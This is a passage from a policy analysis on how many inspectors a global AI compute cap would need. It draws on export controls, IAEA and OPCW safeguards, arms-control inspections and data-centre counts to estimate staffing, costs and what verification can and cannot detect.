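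The most useful lesson for a compute cap is probably that an enforcer needs a duty to decide cases as well as the staff to investigate them. Senator Pete Ricketts has proposed a bill that would have forced a decision on Megaspeed within 30 days. A cap could set similar deadlines for every serious case. The government could still choose not to act, but it would have to make that choice by a known date and be accountable for it.

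### What BIS could bring to a compute cap

BIS would be a good agency to build on for investigating breaches of a compute cap. It can ask chip makers for sales records, and its engineers already sort chips by performance. Its agents know how to follow shipments and payments across borders, and its officers abroad have experience checking foreign buyers. BIS is also getting more information about foreign data centres. In November, Commerce told operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to obtain licences before exporting advanced chips, according to Gulf News. Lau and colleagues describe an interim rule of 16 November that addresses Chinese developers renting restricted chips through overseas data centres.

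The biggest gap in BIS's coverage is domestic sales. Export controls apply when a chip leaves the United States, or when someone moves it between foreign countries. If an American chip maker sells 100,000 chips to an American data centre, nobody has to apply for an export licence, but whoever enforced a compute cap would need to count every one of them. Congress would have to extend BIS's powers to domestic sales or give the job to another body.

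After an export, BIS also loses sight of most chips unless an officer visits. Some of this is fixable. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes certifying chip distributors, using approved logistics companies and requiring those companies to report consignments that don't arrive on time, so that BIS can send someone to check. This would help with a chip's journey to its first buyer, but the chip may change hands or move to another building years later. (The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, takes a different approach, with location checks in the chips themselves.)

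An end-use check also isn't designed to measure computation. An officer can compare serial numbers and confirm that the right company has the chips, but can't tell from this how many FLOP they have performed or whether they were used together for one large training run. A licensed buyer could keep every chip where BIS expects it and still use them to exceed the cap.

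## How large is the IAEA inspectorate, and what may it inspect?

An export officer mainly finds out where chips are. Nuclear inspectors try to find out both where nuclear material is and how its owner is using it, which is closer to what enforcing a compute cap requires. The IAEA in Vienna employs the best-known of these inspectors. Its checks, called safeguards, aim to detect whether a country has diverted nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons.

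### About 275 inspectors in a staff of 870

The IAEA's Department of Safeguards has around 870 staff, including a core group of "over 275 inspectors". The Korea Times' opinion article *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026) reports 800 inspectors, which probably includes nearly everyone in the department. Using that figure as a model for AI enforcement would overestimate how many people visit sites. The department has 3.2 staff per inspector, compared with 2.2 at the NRC. The other staff include analysts who study satellite images, technicians who maintain cameras, and planners.

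In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 in-field verifications, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). They took place at more than 1,400 sites, according to *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an article on the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad that cites the agency's annual statement. That is about five sites and 11 verifications per inspector.

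Inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International, or about 51 days each. The agency's count includes travel and rest, so inspectors spent less time than that at the sites. They spend much of the rest of the year preparing for visits and evaluating their findings.

| Measure | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards staff | About 870 | Early 2020s |
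| Inspectors regularly in the field | Over 275 | Early 2020s |
| Sites where inspectors worked | More than 1,400 | 2025 |
| In-field verifications | Nearly 3,000 | 2025 |
| Calendar days in the field | Over 14,000 | 2023 |
| Verification spending from the regular budget | Roughly €150 million a year | Early 2020s |

The spending comes to about €170,000 per safeguards employee, or €50,000 per verification, though it also pays for laboratories, cameras and satellite images. Voluntary contributions from member countries are additional. The total is roughly twice the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute.

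### How inspectors get in

A country without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material. The IAEA's access starts with the country's declaration of what nuclear material it has and where. The country also reports changes and gives the IAEA the design of each facility. In 2025, 182 countries had such an agreement in force.

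Inspectors then make routine visits to the declared facilities. They compare the records with what is there, measure and sample material, and service the agency's equipment. According to NTI, an American non-profit, they also compare the building with its declared design to confirm that nobody has altered it for another purpose. The standard agreement limits routine inspections at an ordinary reactor to 50 inspector-days a year, and it allows countries to reject individual inspectors.

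Routine inspections are poor at finding what a country hasn't declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that 138 of the 182 countries have in force. It lets inspectors into more places within 24 hours, and sometimes within two. They used this right 183 times in 2018, in about 6% of that year's verifications, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*.

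If the agency still lacks the information it needs, it can request a special inspection at other locations, but it has very rarely done so. North Korea refused one in 1993, and the IAEA could not force its way in.

As a last step, the IAEA's 35-country board can find that a country has broken its agreement and report it to the United Nations Security Council. The IAEA can't fine anyone itself. The Council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto action.

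Those five members also have the weakest obligations to admit inspectors. Under voluntary agreements, the IAEA checks material only at selected facilities in the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France, and these countries can withdraw material from the checks. A compute cap would need its strongest inspection rights in the United States and China, so the IAEA's experience there offers limited help.

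A better precedent comes from arms control between the superpowers. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. They analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that countries inspect each other directly in 95% of the bilateral cases. This supports Scher and colleagues' choice of American and Chinese inspectors, at least while those two countries are the main parties.

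### How much material, and how soon

The IAEA plans around the significant quantity rather than trying to notice every missing gram. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a country could make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kg of plutonium or, in highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the type of uranium atom that a bomb needs.

Before the attacks of June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. At 60%, that contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. This is why journalists write that Iran had enough material for 10 weapons.

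The second planning figure is the detection-time goal, which reflects how quickly a country could turn the material into weapon parts. The goal is one month for highly enriched uranium (IAEA, 2025), three months for the plutonium in spent reactor fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium, the usual reactor fuel.

Together the two figures largely determine how often inspectors must visit. A store with at least one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium needs a check about once a month, while a store of low-enriched uranium may need only one a year. Six such stores of highly enriched uranium would therefore need about as many visits as 72 stores of low-enriched uranium.

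### How 275 people cover 1,400 sites

Inspectors save a lot of work by checking the owner's accounts. According to Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, each facility measures its material and submits an itemised list with the type, quantity, form and location. The IAEA then compares the list with what ought to be there:

unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

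Suppose a plant starts with 500 kg, receives 200 kg, ships 180 kg and finds 519 kg at the end. One kilogram is missing, perhaps only because of measurement error. At a plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, however, a 1% error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so accounting alone can't protect a plant like that.

Sampling reduces the work further. If a store has N identical items, and a thief would need to take d of them to get a significant quantity, the number to check is approximately:

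n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

Here β is the agency's acceptable chance of missing a theft. Suppose there are 1,000 cans, each holding 1 kg of plutonium, and a thief needs eight of them. Inspectors must check about 250 cans to have a 90% chance of catching the theft, or 83 to have a 50% chance.

Seals and cameras make many repeat measurements unnecessary. An inspector who has measured a container can seal it, and on the next visit a colleague only has to confirm that the seal is intact. The agency verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025 and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, some of which send it data remotely. Georgia Tech explains that this equipment keeps the agency's knowledge continuous between visits. If someone removes a camera or breaks a seal, that continuity is lost, and inspectors can't restore it just by coming back.

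The agency also plans safeguards for each country as a whole. Analysts compare the country's declarations with inspection results and outside information, including news and scientific articles that software collects twice a day. Krawec says each analyst covers a set of countries and spends between five minutes and an hour a day curating those articles. If the agency finds no sign of diverted or undeclared material, it can draw what Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024) calls a "broader conclusion" about the country, and can then usually inspect it less often. The agency drew this conclusion for 75 countries in 2025.

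These methods have let the IAEA cover more sites without many more visits. It made 3,011 verifications in 2018, when 1,314 sites were under safeguards, and slightly fewer verifications in 2025, when there were over 1,400 sites. These totals don't show whether the agency would still catch a diversion as reliably.

### Iran since June 2025

The IAEA still employs its inspectors, but they have lost access to Iran's most sensitive nuclear sites. They lost some of that access in February 2021, when Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, the United States joined, and the agency withdrew its inspectors from Iran by the end of the month.

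Inspectors returned for a while. Iran and the agency agreed on inspection procedures in September, and by November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities, as the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the board (IAEA, 2025). They hadn't reached the bombed ones. Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November, according to the text of the agency's latest report in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

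A new war began on 28 February 2026, and the agency pulled its inspectors out of Iran again. By September they had made one inspection in over six months, at the Bushehr power plant, Grossi said in Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı* (2026). They visited Bushehr again that month, but the bombed sites were still closed to them on 19 November (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

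The IAEA is supposed to detect a diversion of highly enriched uranium within a month, but it has been unable to check Iran's stock for 17 months. It believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site, but it doesn't know how much of the total survived. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), it also doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025, the day before inspectors were due there. None of this proves that Iran has diverted anything.

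The IAEA board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to three, with eight abstentions, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Russia and China voted against the resolution and can veto any action in the Council, so the referral will probably have little direct effect.

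A thousand more inspectors would have made almost no difference here. Past inspections were still valuable, because they let the agency say what Iran had before the attacks. A government's refusal to admit inspectors is also a warning. But an AI inspectorate shut out in the same way would have a further problem, because data centres could keep running. Scher and colleagues would require owners to switch off chips that nobody can verify, but inspectors outside the country couldn't confirm that the owners had done so.

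### A stronger right that nobody used

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is smaller than the IAEA, with about 100 inspectors and a total budget of roughly €80 million a year. Its inspectors visit chemical plants as well as military sites, so it has more experience with private industry than most arms-control bodies.

On paper, the OPCW has a much stronger way to investigate suspicions than the IAEA does. Any member country can demand a challenge inspection of another, which may not refuse it. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. But under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, either the United States or China could block an inspection on its own.

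No country requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the chemical weapons treaty. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that countries don't request them when the suspected violator has a powerful protector. They would let unusual computing activity trigger an AI inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. This is a good idea if the trigger is reliable, but false alarms could take up much of a small inspectorate's time.

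### Does the comparison hold for chips?

Nuclear material has physical properties that instruments can measure. Reactor fuel usually contains less than 5% uranium-235 and weapons uranium about 90%, so an inspector can tell them apart. An AI chip, by contrast, is physically the same whether it is doing permitted or forbidden work.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe this as a difference in dual use. They write that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, while the same cluster of chips can train medical models and cyberweapons. This comparison makes the older nuclear and chemical cases sound easier than they were, because enrichment plants can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and many chemicals that the OPCW monitors have ordinary industrial uses.

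The more important difference is that a forbidden training run leaves less physical evidence than a nuclear violation. Uranium particles can stay on a surface for years, and the case against Iran began with such traces. A training run doesn't change the chips, and it produces a file that the developer can copy and send elsewhere. An inspector who arrives a month later has to rely on logs and electricity records, which the owner may have deleted or falsified.

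The usual reply is that inspectors can count chips and that few companies make them. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, thinks inspectors would find the chip supply much easier to inspect than nuclear technology. He notes that the world has nine nuclear powers but only one TSMC and one ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips.

Chips are also easier to account for than plutonium in some ways. They come in whole numbers and can carry serial numbers, so there is no measurement error of 1%. By the sampling formula above, if someone had removed 1,000 chips from a site with 10,000, an inspector would need to check only about 23 at random for a 90% chance of noticing. To notice 16 missing chips, the size of the largest unmonitored cluster under the MIRI plan, the inspector would have to check about 1,340. (Both figures assume that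 the inspector can recognise a dummy chip.)

However, accounting needs a correct initial inventory, and perhaps a million existing chips would be missing from it. Krawec rates the feasibility of compulsory hardware inventories as low for now because no central body could demand them. A treaty could remove that political obstacle, but the missing chips would still be difficult to find.

Counting chips still doesn't show how the owner used them. Inspectors could try to account for computation as the IAEA does for nuclear material, by comparing what the chips could have done with what the owner says they did. But 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, and 8% of that, left unexplained, would be enough for a secret run of 10²⁵ FLOP. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 0.8% would be enough. The plutonium plant poses the same problem, but an owner of chips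 can also describe a forbidden job as a permitted one.

Inspectors may also have less time to catch a violation in AI than in a nuclear program. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from a bomb, and Brundage thinks the equivalent period for some dangerous changes in AI could be hours or less. For training runs, the period depends on the size of the site. The 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days, close to the IAEA's one-month goal for highly enriched uranium, so monthly visits might suffice. A site ten times as large would take about three days, so inspectors would need to live nearby or monitor it remotely all the time.

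Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring as the main method, with visits when something looks wrong. They also expect the inspection rules to need constant revision, because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, while the OPCW still largely uses procedures from 1997. Brundage expects inspectors could keep track of the ten largest data centres, since each costs billions of dollars, but that the top 100 would be much harder and the top 1,000 harder still.

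## How many inspectors would a global compute cap need?

A global compute cap that covered only data centres above about 10 MW would probably need 640 to 1,565 inspectors at those sites. That is roughly two to six times as many as the IAEA has for nuclear material. Watching chip factories would take perhaps a few hundred more, and searching for undeclared chips could take over a thousand people several months. These estimates depend on how many sites there are and how long inspectors stay at each. If the cap also covered small sites, it could need tens of thousands of inspectors, and many of those sites would still be hard to find.

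### Three jobs, one of which gets much harder

A lower threshold affects each of Koopmanschap and Barten's three tasks differently. Monitoring declared sites costs more because the cap covers more of them, but each site is no harder to check. Tracking new chips also still works fairly well, since only a few plants make them. With a much lower threshold, a secret factory could eventually produce chips good enough for a violation, but it would be larger and easier to detect than the data centres that enforcers would have to find at that threshold.

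Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Small sites look like ordinary buildings, so inspectors have far more buildings to rule out, and small sites also have fewer workers who might report a violation. But if enforcers can track new chips, they need to search thoroughly only once, when the cap takes effect. Hidden sites couldn't get new chips after that, and since AI chips usually last only a few years, a hidden cluster would gradually become less useful.

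The eight international proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared deal mostly with declared sites, perhaps because it is easier to write rules for a known building than for an unknown one.

### What the chip counts leave out

Epoch AI traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to specific companies. It attributes 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, many of them smaller companies that a government could identify. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore estimate that around a million chips might stay unaccounted for.

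The 20.2 million is probably a count of H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* gives Google about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies about 20 million worldwide. Newer chips are faster than the H100, so inspectors would have fewer physical chips to count. The total also goes out of date quickly. It had only just passed 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

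Epoch's figure of 15% for the share of chips it placed at particular sites may also be old. It seems to come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which found about 2.5 million H100-equivalents in 13 large American data centres. The catalogue has since grown to 86 sites, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*, but only three are in China, because open sources reveal much less there. This is a serious gap, because a global cap would depend heavily on inspections in China.

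Concentrated ownership would make inspection easier. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, though it has also put their share at about two-thirds. These five companies could therefore declare most of the world's AI chips, and inspectors could start with them while investigators looked for the rest.

### How small a site can enforcers find?

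| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What someone can see from outside | Detection if nobody hides the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | A very large facility, often in the news | Easy |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly works |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like a hospital's | Difficult |
| 100 | About 100 kW | A 12-metre shipping container with ordinary cooling units | No distinctive sign |

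A 10 MW site is recognisable by its cooling equipment, which is unusual for such a small building. Ten thousand H100s fit in roughly 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A row of cooling towers beside a small building is therefore a good reason for an analyst to look more closely.

(The match between 10 MW and 10,000 H100-equivalents is approximate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts a data centre's total power use at about twice the rated power of its chips, so 10 MW would run only about 7,000 H100s. Newer chips do more work for the same power, which pushes the number back up.)

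The evidence for a 10 MW detection limit comes from a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that classifies satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that size, which had capacities from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four data centres are too few to show where detection becomes impossible, and a better program or sharper images might lower the limit.

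Electricity records can help locate data centres, which draw nearly the same power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the US, some of which use up to 500 MW. Millions of ordinary commercial customers each have a demand similar to that of a 100 kW data centre. An owner who generates power on site may not appear in a utility's records.

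All this assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that enforcers can't fully rule out hidden sites of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. They say they have little evidence about deliberate concealment. They also consider only what is technically possible, not legal or commercial obstacles or how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

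### How many sites are there?

The range of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW is the sum of two estimates in *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023): 110 to 225 data centres above 100 MW, and 225 to 1,100 between 10 and 100 MW. Both ranges are 70% confidence intervals. Pilz and Heim added up the sites that big technology companies reported and checked the result against the industry's total power consumption.

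The count has two errors that partly offset each other. It probably misses some company-owned sites and many Chinese ones, and it predates three years of rapid building. But it includes data centres of every kind, and only a small fraction of them held large groups of AI chips in 2023. Inspectors might need one visit to confirm that a site has no AI chips, and could then largely leave it alone.

If the number of sites has grown by 10% a year for three years, in line with the market growth that Pilz and Heim expected, there are now about 450 to 1,760. They thought the world's data-centre capacity was unlikely to grow by more than 40% a year. If the number of sites had grown that fast, there would be 920 to 3,640. The number of sites has probably grown more slowly than capacity, because companies now build much larger ones.

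The chip totals allow a rough check of the 2023 range. If the five biggest owners keep their 14 million H100-equivalents in sites of 100,000, and everyone else's 6 million are in sites of 10,000, there are 140 large sites and 600 smaller ones, or 740 in total. The site sizes are assumptions, but the total is near the middle of the 2023 range, so that range seems usable for AI sites today.

### Visits, permanent posts, or both

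For periodic visits, the number of inspectors is the number of sites, times the inspector-days per site, divided by the days each inspector spends in the field. If a site takes 40 inspector-days a year and each inspector spends 100 days in the field:

335 × 40 ÷ 100 = 134

1,325 × 40 ÷ 100 = 530

Forty inspector-days a year would let two people spend five days at a site every three months. The IAEA's standard agreement allows 50 inspector-days for routine inspections at an ordinary reactor. A hundred field days per inspector is optimistic, because IAEA inspectors average about 51, including travel. At that rate, the same visits would take 263 to 1,039 inspectors.

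Visits every three months would also be too slow to stop many violations, since a site with 10,000 H100s needs only about a month to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Inspectors posted permanently at each site could react sooner. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes about five employees, allowing for holidays and illness, so covering every site would take 1,675 to 6,625 people.

Even that number would leave only one inspector at night responsible for a building with 10,000 chips or more. If the United States and China both insisted on having their own inspector at every site, the number would double. They could avoid some of the doubling if each staffed only the sites in the other's territory, but they would still have to agree on who monitors sites in third countries.

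A mixed system looks more sensible. The largest sites can exceed a cap within days, so they need permanent inspectors, while the others could receive visits. Posting five inspectors at each of the 110 to 225 sites above 100 MW would take 550 to 1,125 people. Visits to the remaining 225 to 1,100 sites would take another 90 to 440, bringing the total to 640 to 1,565.

These inspectors would need analysts, technicians, translators, managers and lawyers. The table adds these support staff using the NRC's ratio of 2.2 and the IAEA's ratio of 3.2.

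| Arrangement | Inspectors | All staff at the NRC's ratio | All staff at the IAEA's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits only | 134–530 | 295–1,170 | 430–1,700 |
| Posts at sites above 100 MW, visits elsewhere | 640–1,565 | 1,410–3,440 | 2,050–5,010 |
| Posts at every site | 1,675–6,625 | 3,690–14,600 | 5,360–21,200 |

The IAEA's ratio probably suits visits better, because an AI inspectorate would also need people to study satellite images and compare declarations. It may be too high for permanent posts, where five inspectors share one site and one set of records.

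### What a lower threshold would do

There are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW. Inspecting each one for 40 inspector-days a year would take 4,000 to 12,000 inspectors, and stationing inspectors permanently at every site would take 50,000 to 150,000. Four inspector-days a year at each site could be enough to enforce a cap and would take only 400 to 1,200 inspectors, but they would have time for little more than counting chips.

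Some proposals would need enforcement at about this scale. Aguirre's plan would regulate clusters above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or about 1,000 H100s, and the MIRI agreement sets its threshold at 16 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between 1,325 and 30,000 sites have at least 1,000 H100-equivalents. At 40 inspector-days per site, inspecting them would take 530 to 12,000 inspectors, a range too wide for planning a budget.

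Even a cap that starts high may have to come down as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency kept tripling each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents would have to drop to about 370 after three years. By then a violator could use a site that satellites can't distinguish from an ordinary business.

Violators could also spread a training run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that sites with around 5,000 chips might carry out a large run together, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, likewise assume that splitting a run between sites will reduce efficiency only slightly. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, but a country planning to cheat would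 have a strong reason to make it true. If the country succeeds, an inspectorate that covers only sites above 10 MW will be too small.

### Inspectors who live at the site

The 30 American missile inspectors at Votkinsk are the best-known precedent for a permanent post in a rival's territory. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, they could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile and x-ray some of them, but, as Scher and colleagues note, the inspectors couldn't go inside the trucks or the factory. Posting 30 inspectors at each data centre above 100 MW would require 3,300 to 6,750 inspectors.

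Watching the gate would also achieve less at a data centre, because a trained model can leave on a small drive or over a cable, while a missile has to leave the factory on something big. From outside, inspectors could measure power, heat and network traffic, but these give only clues about what the chips are doing, not proof. Inspectors would therefore need to work inside the building, and a government may resist this more than it resisted having foreigners at the gate.

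American meat inspection shows that a government can keep a large number of inspectors inside private businesses. A slaughterhouse can't operate unless staff from the Food Safety and Inspection Service are present, and the service employs several thousand inspectors. Stationing inspectors permanently at every large data centre would take about as many. The rule also gives meat companies a reason to want enough inspectors, because a shortage can stop production. A compute cap could give data centre operators the same reason if it made them switch off their chips when no inspector was available.

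However, a meat inspector does much the same checks on each carcass, so the service can train large numbers of people for a well-defined task. A data-centre inspector would have to keep up with changes in hardware and software and recognise when an operator's explanation doesn't make sense. Few people can do this now. Meat inspection is therefore better evidence that governments can organise thousands of inspection posts than that they could find enough qualified people to inspect data centres.

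A global cap could use fewer inspectors by following the model of American nuclear plants, which have two resident inspectors each. Two at every data centre above 10 MW would take 670 to 2,650 people. They would get to know the site and its staff well, but cameras and alarms would have to cover most nights and weekends.

### People for the factories and the search

Inspectors posted at data centres cover only declared sites. To track new chips, inspectors would also have to work where companies make the chips and assemble them into servers. Scher and colleagues write that most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC manufacturing process, which probably only two or three plants can run. Their proposal would also cover memory, packaging, testing and server assembly, which take place at more sites.

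If this came to 20 plants, one permanent post at each would take 100 people, and a team the size of Votkinsk's at each would take 600. The Votkinsk method suits these plants much better than data centres, because the inspectors are again watching for a physical product leaving through a gate. The number of plants is a guess, and counting server assembly could increase it considerably.

The search for hidden chips is harder to estimate. If officials checked each of the 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW once, and each check took three inspector-days, the search would take 30,000 to 90,000 inspector-days. The MIRI agreement allows countries 120 days to find and declare their clusters. If each inspector could spend 60 of those days in the field, the search would need 500 to 1,500 people. Most could be police or regulators on loan from other agencies, since counting chips takes less expertise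 than judging a training run.

But Pilz and Heim counted only places that somebody had labelled a data centre. A secret cluster could be in a warehouse or a factory, and nobody can visit every such building, so investigators would need tips to narrow the search. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. These methods need no new technology. Their success depends on how many people know about the site and how loyal those people are, so the methods should work better against a large project than against a few people with 100 chips.

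### How soon could inspectors be useful?

Inspectors could start some of this work almost at once. Scher and Thiergart write that inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras without waiting for new technology. Most of the other methods they studied need years of research first. Baker and colleagues similarly think whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence could give some assurance after relatively little preparation. They expect countries could get around monitoring devices in or beside the chips until there is substantial progress on security.

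Harack and colleagues sound more pessimistic. They judge that rules on what data centres compute can't be verified today, but could be after five years of serious effort. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because counting chips is much easier than checking their use. An inspectorate that started tomorrow could confirm that 10,000 chips were in the declared building and switched off, but it couldn't reliably confirm that running chips were being used to serve customers rather than to train a forbidden model.

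If inspectors checked use by accounting for computation, they would have to rerun a sample of the operator's declared jobs. The reruns would reveal sensitive code and data, so they would have to take place in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak. Scher and Thiergart say this would be hard to achieve between countries like the United States and China. Until such a data centre exists, extra inspectors would add only limited assurance at sites that keep running.

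People who can count chips, follow shipments and guard switched-off equipment would be worth hiring from the start. A large staff of specialists to compare logs with computations would be less useful until the methods for doing so work, but a smaller group would be needed early to help develop and test them. If a cap took effect within a year, regulators would therefore have to rely more on keeping chips switched off or accept more uncertainty about how chips were being used.

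### Fewer, larger sites

The workload depends much more on the number of sites than on the number of chips. If the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents were all in sites of equal size, the same assumptions would give these totals:

| H100-equivalents per site | Sites | Inspectors for visits | Inspectors for one permanent post per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20,200 | 8,080 | 101,000 |
| 10,000 | 2,020 | 808 | 10,100 |
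| 100,000 | 202 | 81 | 1,010 |

A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would probably need more than one post. But even with four posts each, sites that large would need 4,040 people in total, less than half as many as sites a tenth the size with one post each. Companies have already concentrated some of their computing in large sites for their own reasons. 65 people could have kept a permanent post at each of the 13 American sites that Epoch first catalogued.

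Scher and colleagues would leave large data centres where they are and move smaller clusters into them. The owners would keep their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The technical body could ask a country to consolidate further if its chips were in too many places to monitor. Scher and Thiergart add that if chips were concentrated in fewer countries, the system would need fewer governments to cooperate.

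Moving existing chips to fewer, larger sites could cost far more than it would save on inspectors. Pilz and Heim estimate that a 20 MW data centre costs $100 million to $200 million to build, excluding hardware, or $5 million to $10 million per MW. At about 1 kW per chip, new buildings for the 6 million H100-equivalents outside the five biggest owners would cost $30 billion to $60 billion. Moving from 600 sites of 10,000 chips to 60 sites of 100,000, with one permanently staffed post per site, would save 2,700 inspectors, or $0.9 billion a year at the NRC's cost of about $342,000 per employee.

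The saving in staff therefore wouldn't justify a rapid move, although the better chance of catching a violation might. It would be cheaper to let small declared clusters wear out where they are and send all new chips to large sites. Most of the consolidation could then happen through ordinary replacement within a few years. Enforcers would need many more inspectors during those years than afterwards, and some could be temporary.

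Governments may also dislike having so much of their computing power in a few places. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that other countries could more easily watch such sites, and disable them if their owner broke the agreement. A country that distrusted its rivals might see the same feature as a reason to keep some chips elsewhere.

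## What happens when a regulator has less expertise than the firms it oversees?

Governments could train many people to count chips, but far fewer people can judge whether a frontier AI model is safe, and the companies that build the models also want to hire them. A regulator that can't recruit enough of these experts has to rely on the companies' own. American regulators of aviation and offshore drilling relied heavily on industry expertise before fatal accidents, though those accidents had more than one cause.

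### Pay at regulators and AI companies

Andersson Sundén and colleagues say, without citing a source for either range, that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year and senior engineers in frontier AI earn $500,000 to $3 million. By these figures, even the best-paid inspectors earn about a quarter as much as the lowest-paid of those engineers.

The inspectors' salary range is plausible for the middle grades of the United Nations pay scale, which the IAEA uses. Most UN staff pay no national income tax on their salaries, so the gap in take-home pay is somewhat smaller than the gap in salaries.

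The pay range for engineers probably describes the most sought-after people. *Regulating AI Agents*, which uses salary reports from Glassdoor and Levels.fyi, puts base pay for senior technical staff in AI companies' European offices at $241,000 to $422,000, with some jobs above $724,000. Staff also receive shares, so $500,000 is believable as total pay for a senior engineer, but the salary reports don't confirm the $3 million figure.

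| Employer | Annual pay | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–109,000 | Base pay, senior technical jobs |
| IAEA and OPCW | $80,000–130,000 | Inspectors |
| UK AI Security Institute | £65,000–145,000 | Base pay plus a technical allowance |
| US civil service | Up to $195,200 | Top of the ordinary scale in Washington, 2025 |
| METR | $200,000–340,000 | Technical jobs |
| AI companies in Europe | $241,000–422,000 | Base pay, senior technical jobs, without shares |
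| Frontier AI developers | $500,000–3 million | Senior engineers, probably with shares |

The American figure comes from IFP, a Washington think tank, which estimates that each technical employee at that salary costs the government about $350,000 a year in total. Some federal pay scales go above that salary, up to around $250,000, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*.

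A regulator could afford to close much of this gap. The starting estimate for an American licensing body included 130 inspectors and reviewers. Raising their salaries from $195,200 to $400,000 each would add about $27 million a year to a budget of roughly $90 million, which is a large increase for a small agency, though very little for a government. Civil-service rules are usually the harder problem, because they make it awkward to pay an official twice as much as her manager.

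Regulators face obstacles to hiring besides pay. The EU AI Office has had trouble filling positions because the European Commission recruits slowly and tries to balance nationalities, according to *Regulating AI Agents*. The office also competes for the same specialists with EU member states, which are building their own AI regulators.

### Allowances, short terms and borrowed staff

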